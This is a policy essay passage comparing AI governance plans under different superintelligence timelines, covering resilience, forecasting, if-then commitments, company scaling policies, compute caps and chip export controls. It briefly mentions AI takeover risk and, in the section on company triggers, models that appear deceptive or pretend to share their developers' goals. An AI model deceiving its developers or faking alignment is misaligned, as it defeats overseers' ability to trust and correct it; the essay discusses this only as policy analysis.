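Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to planning from a date. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argue that AI will change society gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and that people will stay in control of it. They also think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a comparable record nor a precise model. They therefore rely on personal judgment, and their estimates can differ by orders of magnitude.

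They want governments to prefer policies that "remain helpful, or at least not harmful" if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They call this strategy resilience, meaning the ability to cope with harm when it comes. They recommend many measures that would be useful on any timeline, such as early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical experts in government. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, from May 2024, had already called for more work on adapting society alongside limits on what AI can do.

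The two views conflict over who should have powerful AI. Someone worried about superintelligence would want few companies to have powerful AI, so that governments could watch them. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about people using AI to gain power over others, and think that keeping it in a few hands would increase that danger. They recommend releasing some models openly and having several competing regulators. They concede that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they want governments to adopt them cautiously and be ready to change them if needed.

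*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a second essay by the same writers (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), considers the drawbacks of emergency powers. It treats a measure as more extraordinary the more it restricts people before any harm has happened, restricts people other than those who would do the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Many emergency measures do at least two of these. Aguirre's pause at the president's request would do all three, if one thinks the danger comes mainly from people who misuse AI.

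Kapoor and Narayanan think presidents will be tempted by such measures because they are faster and easier than building resilience, though that doesn't make them more effective. A president can act alone to restrict a few AI companies, for instance by invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the government emergency powers over industry. Resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and hospitals and power companies to improve their defenses.

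They also expect the restrictions to grow. If rivals can match a leading model within months, a government that wants to keep the model's abilities from spreading has to restrict the rivals' models too, then openly released ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Their main precedent is encryption. The US government once limited exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released his code. Encouragingly, courts and later administrations undid most of this, and encryption now protects online banking. But governments don't always give such powers back. They also mention that terrorist attacks with dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance.

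Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI may soon help terrorists make biological weapons or attack power grids. But in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025), she argues against trying to keep such AI from them indefinitely. Although the best models keep getting more expensive to build, the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. Work that needs one of the world's largest computing clusters today can often run on a gaming computer a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

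Her alternative is to use the "adaptation buffer", the period between the first model with a dangerous ability and the time when almost anyone can get one. Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their security. Delaying the release of new models and better forecasting which abilities are coming would both lengthen the buffer.

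Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and widely available ones at a few months at most. They use this as an argument against restrictions, but such a short buffer may also leave too little time for adaptation. If a screening system takes two years to set up and the buffer lasts six months, the work has to start 18 months before any model has the dangerous ability. Officials would need forecasts to know when to begin, although they would be forecasting particular abilities and not superintelligence.

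If several new dangers appeared within a few years, along with economic disruption and a risk of losing control of AI, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Chip controls can't stop someone from running a model in a basement, but they could still limit how many companies can train the most advanced models. People also have no experience of adapting to machines smarter than themselves. Her argument therefore doesn't count against MIRI's halt, which is about such machines.

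### What happens when the date passes?

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord worries about what happens to people who name a year and turn out to be wrong. Academics may mean a median date, he writes, but most people treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027 because so many people have heard of *AI 2027*. If AI still hasn't transformed the world by 2035, he thinks the people who warned about it may have lost much of their influence. They would then find it harder to get support for slow institutions, even though there turned out to be time to build them.

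An emergency measure can also do harm if superintelligence comes late. Ord points out that by 2035 China would have had 13 years after the first American chip controls to build its own chip industry, and might have pulled ahead. He says the White House considered this danger when it drafted the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

A near date can also be an argument for racing. If a treaty would take five years and superintelligence is two years away, cooperation is no longer an option, and a government that fears China may conclude that all it can do is try to get there first. Racing would then bring the date closer and leave even less time for a treaty. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage warns that rapid development is already leading companies to cut corners, which could result in accidents, misuse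 or war. Sarah Kreps argues nearly the opposite in the same collection. She thinks the main danger is a long period when nobody knows how close AGI is and rivals can misjudge each other, so getting there faster might make the world more stable. Her argument assumes that the situation becomes clearer once someone has AGI. If takeoff is fast, rivals may have very little time to understand the situation before they have to react.

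### Starting the slow work early

Despite these objections, if superintelligence is two years away, an institution that takes five years to build won't be ready, and someone who is sure of that date is right to work on other things. But hardly anyone should be that sure. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so a project that takes five years keeps about 80% of its expected value. The loss is much larger on shorter timelines. He calculates that one of Kokotajlo's forecasts implies a 28% chance that expert-level AI arrives during the current presidential term and a 35% chance that it arrives in the next. That leaves a 37% chance that an institution completed in January 2033, six years from now, would be ready in time. Those odds are good enough to justify starting work on an institution that could prevent a catastrophe.

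Long lead times are also a reason to begin at once. Ord argues that officials who wait until they are certain will have only "knee-jerk" responses left. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock therefore propose avoiding heavy regulation for now, but giving governments the staff, information and legal powers to regulate well if it becomes necessary. If governments wait until the risks are unmistakable, they write, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". Kapoor and Narayanan, who disagree with most of the plans about superintelligence, reach a similar view, warning that governments that don't invest in resilience now may later have to take extraordinary measures that are harsher and less effective.

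An institution created early can later serve a new purpose, as the IAEA did. When diplomats negotiated its statute, only three countries had nuclear weapons, and according to the University of Vienna's *The IAEA's Early History*, nonproliferation wasn't yet a term in policy. By the time the NPT needed inspectors, the agency had existed for more than twelve years. If governments had waited for the treaty before creating an inspectorate, inspections would have started even later. On a smaller scale, the European Commission has its new powers now because the EU began work on its law in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators later added rules for general-purpose models.

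Building up governments' capacity has risks of its own. Bullock (2026) admits that a libertarian might expect a government with new powers to invent problems to use them on. He can't promise that the powers won't be abused, but he expects companies to prefer competent regulators if a frightened public suddenly demands action. One reader doubted that the United States could build such capacity at present. He cited a June 2026 Supreme Court ruling that let the president dismiss the members of the Federal Trade Commission, which he thought would make it hard to keep expert staff. Britain has done better. Bullock credits its AI Security Institute with early successes and notes that it gets ten times the funding of its American counterpart.

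Emergency measures can also give slower ones time to take effect. For example, if Kokotajlo's rule about using chips for customers halved the pace of progress from January 2027, takeoff would move from the end of 2028 to the end of 2030. An inspectorate begun on the same day and built at the IAEA's pace would be ready in September 2030, a few months before takeoff. That margin is far too small to rely on, and if the rule slowed progress by only a quarter, takeoff would come a year before the inspectorate was ready. Without the rule, the inspectorate would be nearly two years late. The combination fails if officials treat the emergency measure as enough and don't start on the inspectorate.

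## Does it matter whether a plan uses one date or a range?

An inspectorate that takes four years to build will be ready in time if superintelligence is exactly six years away. If six years is only someone's median estimate, the inspectorate could easily have a one-in-three chance of being late. A government choosing between fast and slow measures therefore needs more than a single date.

The plans express their uncertainty about timing in several ways:

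| What the plan gives | Examples | What a reader still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario year | *AI 2027*; the 2030 default in *AI 2040* | How likely the other years are |
| A window | Anthropic's "late 2026 or early 2027"; ControlAI's three to 15 years | The chance that the date falls inside it |
| A target | OpenAI's March 2028 | The chance that the company meets it |
| A distribution | The AI Futures Project's forecasts, published separately from its scenarios | How far to trust the forecasters' judgment |
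| No firm date | MIRI; the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement | When most measures have to be ready |

Aguirre's "two to five years" is a range of medians for different definitions of AGI, not a window for its arrival under one definition. Aschenbrenner names 2027 and also gives a rough distribution, arguing that most of the probability falls in this decade.

A range is much more useful with a probability attached. Dario Amodei came close to giving one in February 2025, when he said he expected a country of geniuses "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)" (quoted in Toby Ord's Forethought essay). Anthropic gave no probability for its own range, so Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumed about 50%, compared with his own 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive within that range, the odds should shift towards Greenblatt's view by a factor of less than two (94%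 against 50%). If it does, they should shift towards Anthropic's view by a factor of about eight. Greenblatt therefore warned against concluding too much from a single miss, though he wants the people who made the prediction to admit it if they turn out to be wrong.

### How AI 2027 seemed to retreat

*AI 2027* uses a year close to the one its authors thought most likely, and Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 at publication. Eli Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote two endings partly because a single ending might have made them look too confident. But both endings follow an intelligence explosion in 2027, so they show uncertainty about the outcome but not about the date.

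Newspapers later compared the old modal year with new figures of other kinds, and reported that the team had pushed its forecast back. Such a comparison can make a forecast seem to have moved later when it hasn't changed. Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 8% in 2030, and spreads the other 47% evenly over the next twenty years. Her mode is 2027 and her median is August 2030. If she publishes the mode this year and the median next year, a reporter could write that she has pushed her forecast back by three years, although her probabilities are the same.

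Kokotajlo's forecast had moved later, but by less than the headlines implied. His modal year moved from about 2027 to 2028, a shift of about one year, and his median moved from 2028 to December 2030, a shift of about two and a half years. The *Washington Post* compared the old mode with the new median, which made the shift look like about three and a half years. The AI Futures Project also complained that several papers had attributed its website's default forecast to Kokotajlo, when the site had calculated it from Lifland's inputs.

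A median can also move later because time passes. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the forecaster in the example has to drop the 20% she placed on it arriving by then and rescale the rest. Her median then moves from August 2030 to the end of 2033, even if she learns nothing else. Readers who see only the median may mistake this change for a loss of confidence in her reasoning.

### Planning for the median and planning for the spread

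The numbers in this example are invented. At the start of 2027, a government estimates a 25% chance that superintelligence will arrive by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by the end of 2032 and a 75% chance by the end of 2042. It has begun to build an inspectorate that will be ready at the end of 2030. It could also restrict large training runs until then, at a high cost to its AI companies.

The whole spread of dates gives a 37.5% chance that superintelligence will arrive before the inspectorate is ready. That is the 25% chance of arrival by the end of 2028, plus half of the 25% chance spread over the next four years, since the inspectorate is ready midway through them. A planner who uses only the median expects superintelligence in 2032, two years after the inspectorate is ready, so she sees no need for the restrictions.

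The first planner also makes the opposite mistake. She would reject a research program that pays off at the end of 2037 as five years too late, even though there is a 37.5% chance that superintelligence won't have arrived by then.

To decide on the restrictions, the second planner needs three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence arrives before the inspectorate is ready, *L* the expected loss that the restrictions would prevent if it did, and *C* their extra cost. If superintelligence arrives later, the restrictions prevent nothing, because the inspectorate has taken over. Their expected benefit is therefore *p* times *L*, and the government should adopt them when

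p × L > C

Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, and the restrictions would cut its probability by ten percentage points if superintelligence arrived while they were in force. Then *L* is 100. If the restrictions cost 20 units, their expected benefit of 37.5 is well above their cost. They would be worth adopting at any *p* above 20%, which is *C* divided by *L*.

| What changes | p | L | C | p × L | Adopt? |
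|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | 100 | 20 | 37.5 | Yes |
| The inspectorate is ready at the end of 2027 | 12.5% | 100 | 20 | 12.5 | No |
| The restrictions cut the risk by only four points | 37.5% | 40 | 20 | 15 | No |
| The restrictions cost twice as much | 37.5% | 100 | 40 | 37.5 | No, narrowly |
| The government expects much later dates | 5% | 100 | 20 | 5 | No |
| It expects later dates but counts a catastrophe as ten times worse | 5% | 1,000 | 20 | 50 | Yes |

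In the second row, the cost is a lump sum. If the restrictions instead cost five units a year, one year of them would cost only five and be worth having. In the last row, the government has late dates but more reason to adopt the restrictions than the government in the first row, because it cares more about the outcome. So two people who disagree about an emergency measure may still agree about timelines.

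*C* has to include any damage to the slower measure. For example, if the restrictions made a rival country refuse to admit inspectors, the damage could easily outweigh the benefit. The date hardly matters for measures that cost little. If hiring people to test AI models cost one unit and prevented the same loss, it would be worthwhile at any *p* above 1%.

### Triggers instead of dates

Governments and companies can also tie a measure to what AI can do. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes promises of the form "if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place", under which the developer delays its work if the safeguards aren't ready. In the main example, the capability is advising a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The developer could then release the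 model only if determined users reliably failed to get that advice, and would have to store the model where terrorists were very unlikely to be able to steal it.

People with very different timelines can accept the same commitment to add safeguards when an AI capability appears. Those who expect the capability soon will expect to need the safeguards soon, while those who think it is decades away will expect to pay for little more than testing.

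Ideally, researchers would test a model by asking novices to make a weapon with its help and comparing them with a group working without it, but nobody can safely run that experiment. Researchers could use a harmless pathogen instead, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model questions about biology, which is quick. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from being dangerous, but researchers learn little if it passes.

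The trigger also has to leave time to respond. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can complete hacking tasks that take a person 160 hours, the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, and the safeguards take a year to build. The developer then has to set the trigger three doublings earlier, at 20 hours. So it still needs a forecast of how fast AI is improving, even though it doesn't need to know the date.

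Triggers are a poor way to start institutions that take years to build. If an inspectorate takes four years to set up, its trigger would have to come twelve doublings of AI task length early, at tasks of a little over two minutes, and AI had already passed that point by early 2025. Someone who shares MIRI's fear that there may be no clear warning will also doubt that any trigger is safe for superintelligence itself.

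### Have companies followed their triggers?

Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections against theft and against help with chemical and biological weapons as a precaution, though it wasn't sure that its models had passed the threshold. In its account of the policy's third version, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but it can't show that the risk is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

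In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now presents capability thresholds as recommendations for the whole industry, alongside a shorter list of things the company will do by itself.

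In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to notice that a model had passed a threshold, because admitting it could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. They add that the pause had always been conditional, since a footnote let the company relax its safeguards if rivals weren't matching them. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep, and they note that the new policy hasn't weakened any protection already in place.

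The new version of the policy is less useful as an early warning because it drops the first of the old version's two thresholds for automated AI research. That threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The remaining threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

People had read the footnote differently. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic recalls Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them "to a mast". Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie paper, led the work on the version that dropped the pause.

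OpenAI acted on its trigger in August 2026 by pausing some work on Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company did so because it "cannot rule out" that the model's hacking ability had reached the level its policy calls critical. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The Carnegie paper recommends acting on suspicion because proof may come too late.

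According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra later scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. While taking that test, Astra found two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then restarted its largest paused training run under stricter security, and four days later, on 1 September, it confirmed the critical rating. It judged its safeguards good enough for release.

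The trigger therefore changed how OpenAI worked for several weeks, at some expense. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. But OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the safeguards were sufficient. Its two-week pause in July followed the attack on Hugging Face rather than the crossing of a threshold, and the company now says it needs an approach beyond its existing framework.

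*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, argues that companies should pause because they have already passed the triggers people would have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' goals. Triggers are easy to write after the event, and someone in 2020 might have asked for stronger evidence. Still, the post is right about the danger of people getting used to each warning sign as it appears. A written threshold helps with that only if the company can't rewrite it after seeing what it would have to give up. So far, companies have kept to their triggers when the response was a safeguard they could manage, and Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause before it had to act on it.

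### Spreading the bets

Another way to plan without a date is to fund a portfolio of measures that suit different arrival times, as Ord argues in his Forethought essay. His median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. By transformative AI, he means AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the pace of science. Even Kokotajlo, whom people associate with very short timelines, had an 80% range in early 2026 that ran from 2027 to beyond 2050.

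The August 2026 interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists common errors, including treating "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual. Ord compares an official who picks a convenient date from a range of possible dates to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

If a government preparing for both 2028 and 2045 compromises by doing everything at a pace that suits 2036, it will be too slow for the first date and may waste the chance to do something better for the second. It needs a portfolio, with some measures that work almost at once and others that it leaves alone long enough to mature. It also needs someone who can see the whole portfolio, because each specialist will tend to prepare for the date they find most likely.

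Ord thinks the world does too little to prepare for AI arriving early, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little to prepare for it arriving late. He guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be their best option about half the time after accounting for the chance that AI arrives first. His examples include founding a research field, writing a book and rising through a government department.

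### Where does effort do the most good?

A portfolio still has to put more effort into some dates than others, and people disagree about whether the likelihood of each date should decide how much it gets. Greenblatt thinks effort aimed at early dates does more good, because few people are working on the problem now and many more will be if AI takes another decade. An early arrival is also easier to prepare for, because the leading companies, methods and politicians will probably be much the same as today's.

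Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) replies that this leaves out how good the future would be if the effort succeeded. The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is how much it lowers the probability of a takeover, multiplied by the value of a future without one. Comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, both of the note's estimators find the 2035 future the most valuable. A small group is more likely to seize power if automation comes in 2027, and China is more likely to lead if it comes in 2045.

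The note values the 2035 future about 30 to 50% more highly than the 2027 one. To do as much good in the 2027 world, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 world would therefore have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points. The note finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once would manage this. Funders probably wouldn't, because new organizations take time to hire and grow. People trying to improve the future in other ways, assuming there is no takeover, should probably focus on later dates, when humanity is more likely to have survived to benefit.

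These numbers are fragile. One estimator's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the published 0.14, though correcting this doesn't change the ranking. More seriously, according to the note, estimates made on a different day could have put the 2027 future first.

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 essay, shows how much depends on such guesses. In its example, someone is deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective afterwards, with no benefit after 2036. If transformative AI arrives at the end of 2033, the median in the example, the two options are equal, because seven years of ordinary work are worth the same as five years at 1.4 times the value.

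The essay then replaces the median with Greenblatt's rough estimate of when the important decisions about AI will happen: 15% before 2029, 25% in the next four years, 20% in the four after that, and the rest later. Starting work at once covers the first three periods, which total 60 points. Taking the degree misses the period before 2029 and covers only 45 points, but at 1.4 times the value they are worth 63, so the degree is the better choice. Finally, the essay assumes that work before 2029 does three times as much good as work in the following eight years. Starting at once is then worth 90 points, compared with 63 for the degree.

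The degree would be the worse choice at any multiplier above 1.2. The essay's figure of three comes from survey answers to a slightly different question, and the essay's author says the figure may be totally wrong. Someone who accepts every date in the example could therefore still make either choice, depending on the multiplier, which nobody has measured.

The argument for working on a problem because others neglect it is weaker for a government than for an individual. A researcher can expect others to join in later, but a legislature that puts off creating an inspectorate can't assume anyone else will set one up. It should compare what each measure would prevent with what it would cost, and give less weight to how many other people are working on the problem.

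## Which prescriptions would change if superintelligence came in the 2040s?

Superintelligence could arrive in the 2040s for either of two reasons. Technical progress might be slow enough that it arrives in 2045 without anyone delaying it. Or governments might hold AI back, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, where the default arrival date is 2030 and a treaty delays it by ten years. The world would have different amounts of computing power, knowledge and trust when superintelligence arrived, depending on which of these happened.

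Under Plan A, governments know where nearly all the chips are. If superintelligence comes late only because progress is slow, companies will have bought chips for another fifteen years without anyone tracking them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce the equivalent of nearly 100 million H100 chips in 2028, up from 23 million in 2026. If production stayed at the 2028 level and chips lasted five years, the equivalent of about 500 million H100s would be running in 2042. Someone who then found a missing idea could quickly use it on many of those chips, so takeoff could still be very fast. The stock would be much smaller if progress was slow because investors had stopped paying for chips.

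Plan A also gives researchers several years with expert-level AI before anyone builds something better. Slow progress gives them more time with weaker models, but it doesn't guarantee a long pause at expert level. A successful treaty would also give the United States and China years of experience with inspections. They might have no such experience after fifteen uneventful years, and few people might still be listening to warnings about AI.

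Slow progress would be a reason to revise the plans, but a delay that results from following them would not. This section therefore assumes that a government could be confident superintelligence won't arrive before 2040 whatever anyone does. Few authors have said what they would want in that case, so most of the judgments below are inferred from the reasons they give for their plans. A measure counts as weakened if there is less reason to adopt it now, and as reversed if the government should do the opposite.

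### How long does a compute cap last?

MIRI's draft treaty prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP today uses 500 times as much. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls by a factor of *g* each year, a run at the cap matches today's larger run after

years = ln 500 / ln *g*

The best-known estimate of *g*, by Ho and colleagues in 2024, is 3x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's guess of about 4x and a study of open models that found about 3x. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many models on a common scale of ability, gives a central estimate of 6x, and about 9x, with a range of 3x to 40x, for the models with the best algorithms of their time.

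Some estimates of annual algorithmic progress are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16x to 60x using models released between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates whose error bars run from 1.1x to 300x. Its author's best guess is 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, but the author admits that this answer might change from day to day.

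| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Years until a 10²⁴ FLOP run matches today's 5×10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| 2x | 9.0 |
| 3x | 5.7 |
| 6x | 3.5 |
| 10x | 2.7 |
| 16x | 2.2 |
| 60x | 1.5 |

The higher figures may suit this question better than they seem to. MIRI's estimate is for catch-up, or how quickly developers can match an existing ability with less computation, and the larger model in this example already exists. Developers can train a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the computation. Once the capped models caught up, though, there would be no better model to train them on.

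There is also some evidence that a cap would itself slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gains to two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. The gains from the transformer grow with the scale of training, so developers below a cap might benefit less from new ideas of that kind. But the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of MIRI's cap, so this is only suggestive.

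If a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP adopted in 2027 has to last until 2042, algorithms will have fifteen years to improve. At 3x a year, officials would have to cut the cap by a factor of 14 million to keep abilities constant. That would leave about 7×10¹⁶ FLOP, which one H100 can perform in 70 seconds. The trend can't be trusted that far ahead, but even at 2x a year, one H100 could complete the permitted run in less than nine hours. A fixed cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would hold abilities below those of today's larger run until 2042 only if algorithms improved by no more than about 1.5x a year, which is slower than any of the central estimates.

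So governments would have to keep tightening the cap or restrict the research that undermines it. Tightening eventually becomes impractical. At 3x a year, MIRI's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored clusters would have to fall to a single chip within about two and a half years. Computing also gets cheaper, by about 1.3x a year according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). At that rate, the price of 16 H100s' worth of computing power would fall from $500,000 in 2025 to about $10,000 in 2040. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* expects that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubts that anyone could or should monitor them.

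A cap on training computation would be more effective in one way if superintelligence would otherwise arrive in the 2040s, because the dangerous level would be far above today's models. Suppose training computation and algorithmic efficiency each double every year and would together produce superintelligence at the start of 2045. If a cap froze training at its present scale in January 2027, all 36 doublings would have to come from algorithms, which would take until 2063. A cap without research restrictions would then be enough. But officials in 2027 wouldn't know that the dangerous level was so far away, and if they did, they would have little reason to cap anything yet. The prescription of an immediate cap therefore counts as weakened.

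If current methods stall, superintelligence may come from a different approach that needs far less computation. MIRI's team concedes that its agreement wouldn't withstand this, and such a change of method becomes more likely the longer superintelligence takes to arrive.

### What would fifteen more years do to export controls?

The export controls look effective over the next few years. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a Council on Foreign Relations article that favors keeping the controls, gives a similar figure for 2026 and a forecast of 2% for 2027.

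The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign memory before the controls on it took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Making processors is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of AI processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them.

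Even if China's memory production grows 18-fold by the end of 2030, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18% as much computing power that year as Nvidia makes in 2028. Epoch thinks Huawei may catch up eventually, but probably not by 2030.

Lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon, is the hardest to replace. Only the Dutch company ASML sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and export rules keep them out of China. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print the finest layers in several passes. An expert quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China can make advanced chips without EUV, but the bill keeps growing* says that three passes cost about as much as one EUV exposure, and four cost more.

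*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* suggests, based on ASML's history, that China will make immersion DUV machines, the more advanced type, at commercial scale in the mid-2030s and EUV machines in the late 2030s. About a month later, according to ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), a state-backed company in Shanghai was already mass-producing immersion machines. It expected to deliver about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML planned to ship 130 in 2026. The forecast is about commercial scale, so five machines that still contain Japanese parts don't refute it, but they make its mid-2030s date look rather late.

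Estimates for EUV vary more. TechRepublic's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project'* relays a Reuters report that China has a crude prototype and hopes to make working chips with it by 2028, though 2030 is more realistic. *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, reports that a Huawei executive has confirmed the work but gave no completion date.

All these dates fall before 2045. If superintelligence comes that late, the controls will probably have delayed China's chip industry without stopping it. Suppose Nvidia still makes 25 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2030, roughly the ratio today, and its output then grows by 10% a year. Huawei would catch up in 2042 if its output grew by 44% a year. That is fast, but slower than in Epoch AI's optimistic case for the years before 2030, in which Huawei's output roughly doubles every year.

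The controls also give Chinese chipmakers customers they might otherwise have lost to Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion in 2026, as Nvidia's share of the Chinese market collapses. Someone sure of a date in the 2040s could therefore argue for selling chips to China now, so that its companies keep depending on them, and cutting off the supply when superintelligence is near.

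I doubt that selling Nvidia's chips to China again would persuade Beijing to abandon its EUV program, which TrendForce (2026) describes as a secretive, state-backed effort that people compare to the Manhattan Project. If superintelligence came in the 2040s, the case for chip controls would be weaker, and perhaps there would be a case against them. The case for controls on lithography machines would weaken less, because those will probably take China the longest to replace.

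### Which emergency measures could wait?

The case for an immediate halt would be weaker, because governments could allow years of frontier training before it became dangerous. The leader of the campaign group PauseAI US argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that an indefinite pause is good policy on any timeline, and that a measure that depends on every small change in the forecasts is probably too finicky to pursue. That argument is reasonable when a forecast moves by a year or two, but less convincing when the date moves from 2030 to 2045, since a halt has downsides in every year it lasts. The case for preparing to halt would stay the same, because unmonitored chips would keep accumulating.

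The case for a government-led project also weakens. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord advises people who take long timelines seriously to be less keen on approaches tailored to today's world, including its current leaders. A project founded in 2027 would go through five presidential elections before 2045, so nobody can support it because they trust the people who would be in charge.

If superintelligence came in the 2040s, the case for better security at AI companies would be unchanged, but the case for extreme security would be weaker. In *Import AI 405*, Jack Clark of Anthropic (2025) worries about which measures he would regret if powerful AI came late. He lists better security among the things worth doing on any timeline, but thinks companies would regret extreme security because it makes life unpleasant for staff, slows research, and might lead companies to abandon strict security altogether.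 The compute-cap arithmetic supports him. If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, a rival could match a model stolen in 2027 with a five-hundredth of the original computation before the end of 2032.

Clark also thinks investing in electricity is worthwhile whether powerful AI arrives in 2030, 2035 or 2040. A late date removes the need to build tens of gigawatts within a few years, and probably reverses Aschenbrenner's choice of natural gas, which he made for speed. Power plants built too early would still be useful in 2045, but if chips last about five years, companies would have replaced those in a 2030 cluster about three times by then.

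### Which measures gain from the extra time?

In March 2025, Clark also thought companies and governments might regret mandatory outside testing of models before release. He expected it to slow development and provoke the kind of opposition that a California AI safety bill had met the year before. But after the security flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, the case for testing no longer depends on when superintelligence arrives. Plans would still call for mandatory testing and audits if it came in the 2040s, though regulators would have to keep updating the tests.

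The case for alignment research would be stronger overall. Someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 and finishes in 2032 would have ten years to work on the problem before 2042, but would probably be too late if superintelligence came in 2030. However, the emphasis should shift toward basic theory and training new researchers, which are more likely to remain useful. Ord points out that the transformer didn't exist nine years before he wrote, so research on the quirks of current models could be obsolete by the 2040s.

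The case for an agreement between the United States and China also becomes stronger, because even a treaty that took as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty could be ready in time. But chips may become harder to track. Most advanced AI chips now come from a few companies in the United States and allied countries. If China builds its own chip industry in the meantime, inspectors will have a second supply chain to watch and the United States will have less to offer in exchange for access. Ord adds that by 2035 China may have invaded Taiwan, where most of the West's advanced chips are made. The two governments should therefore begin tracking chips early, even if they leave limits on training until later.

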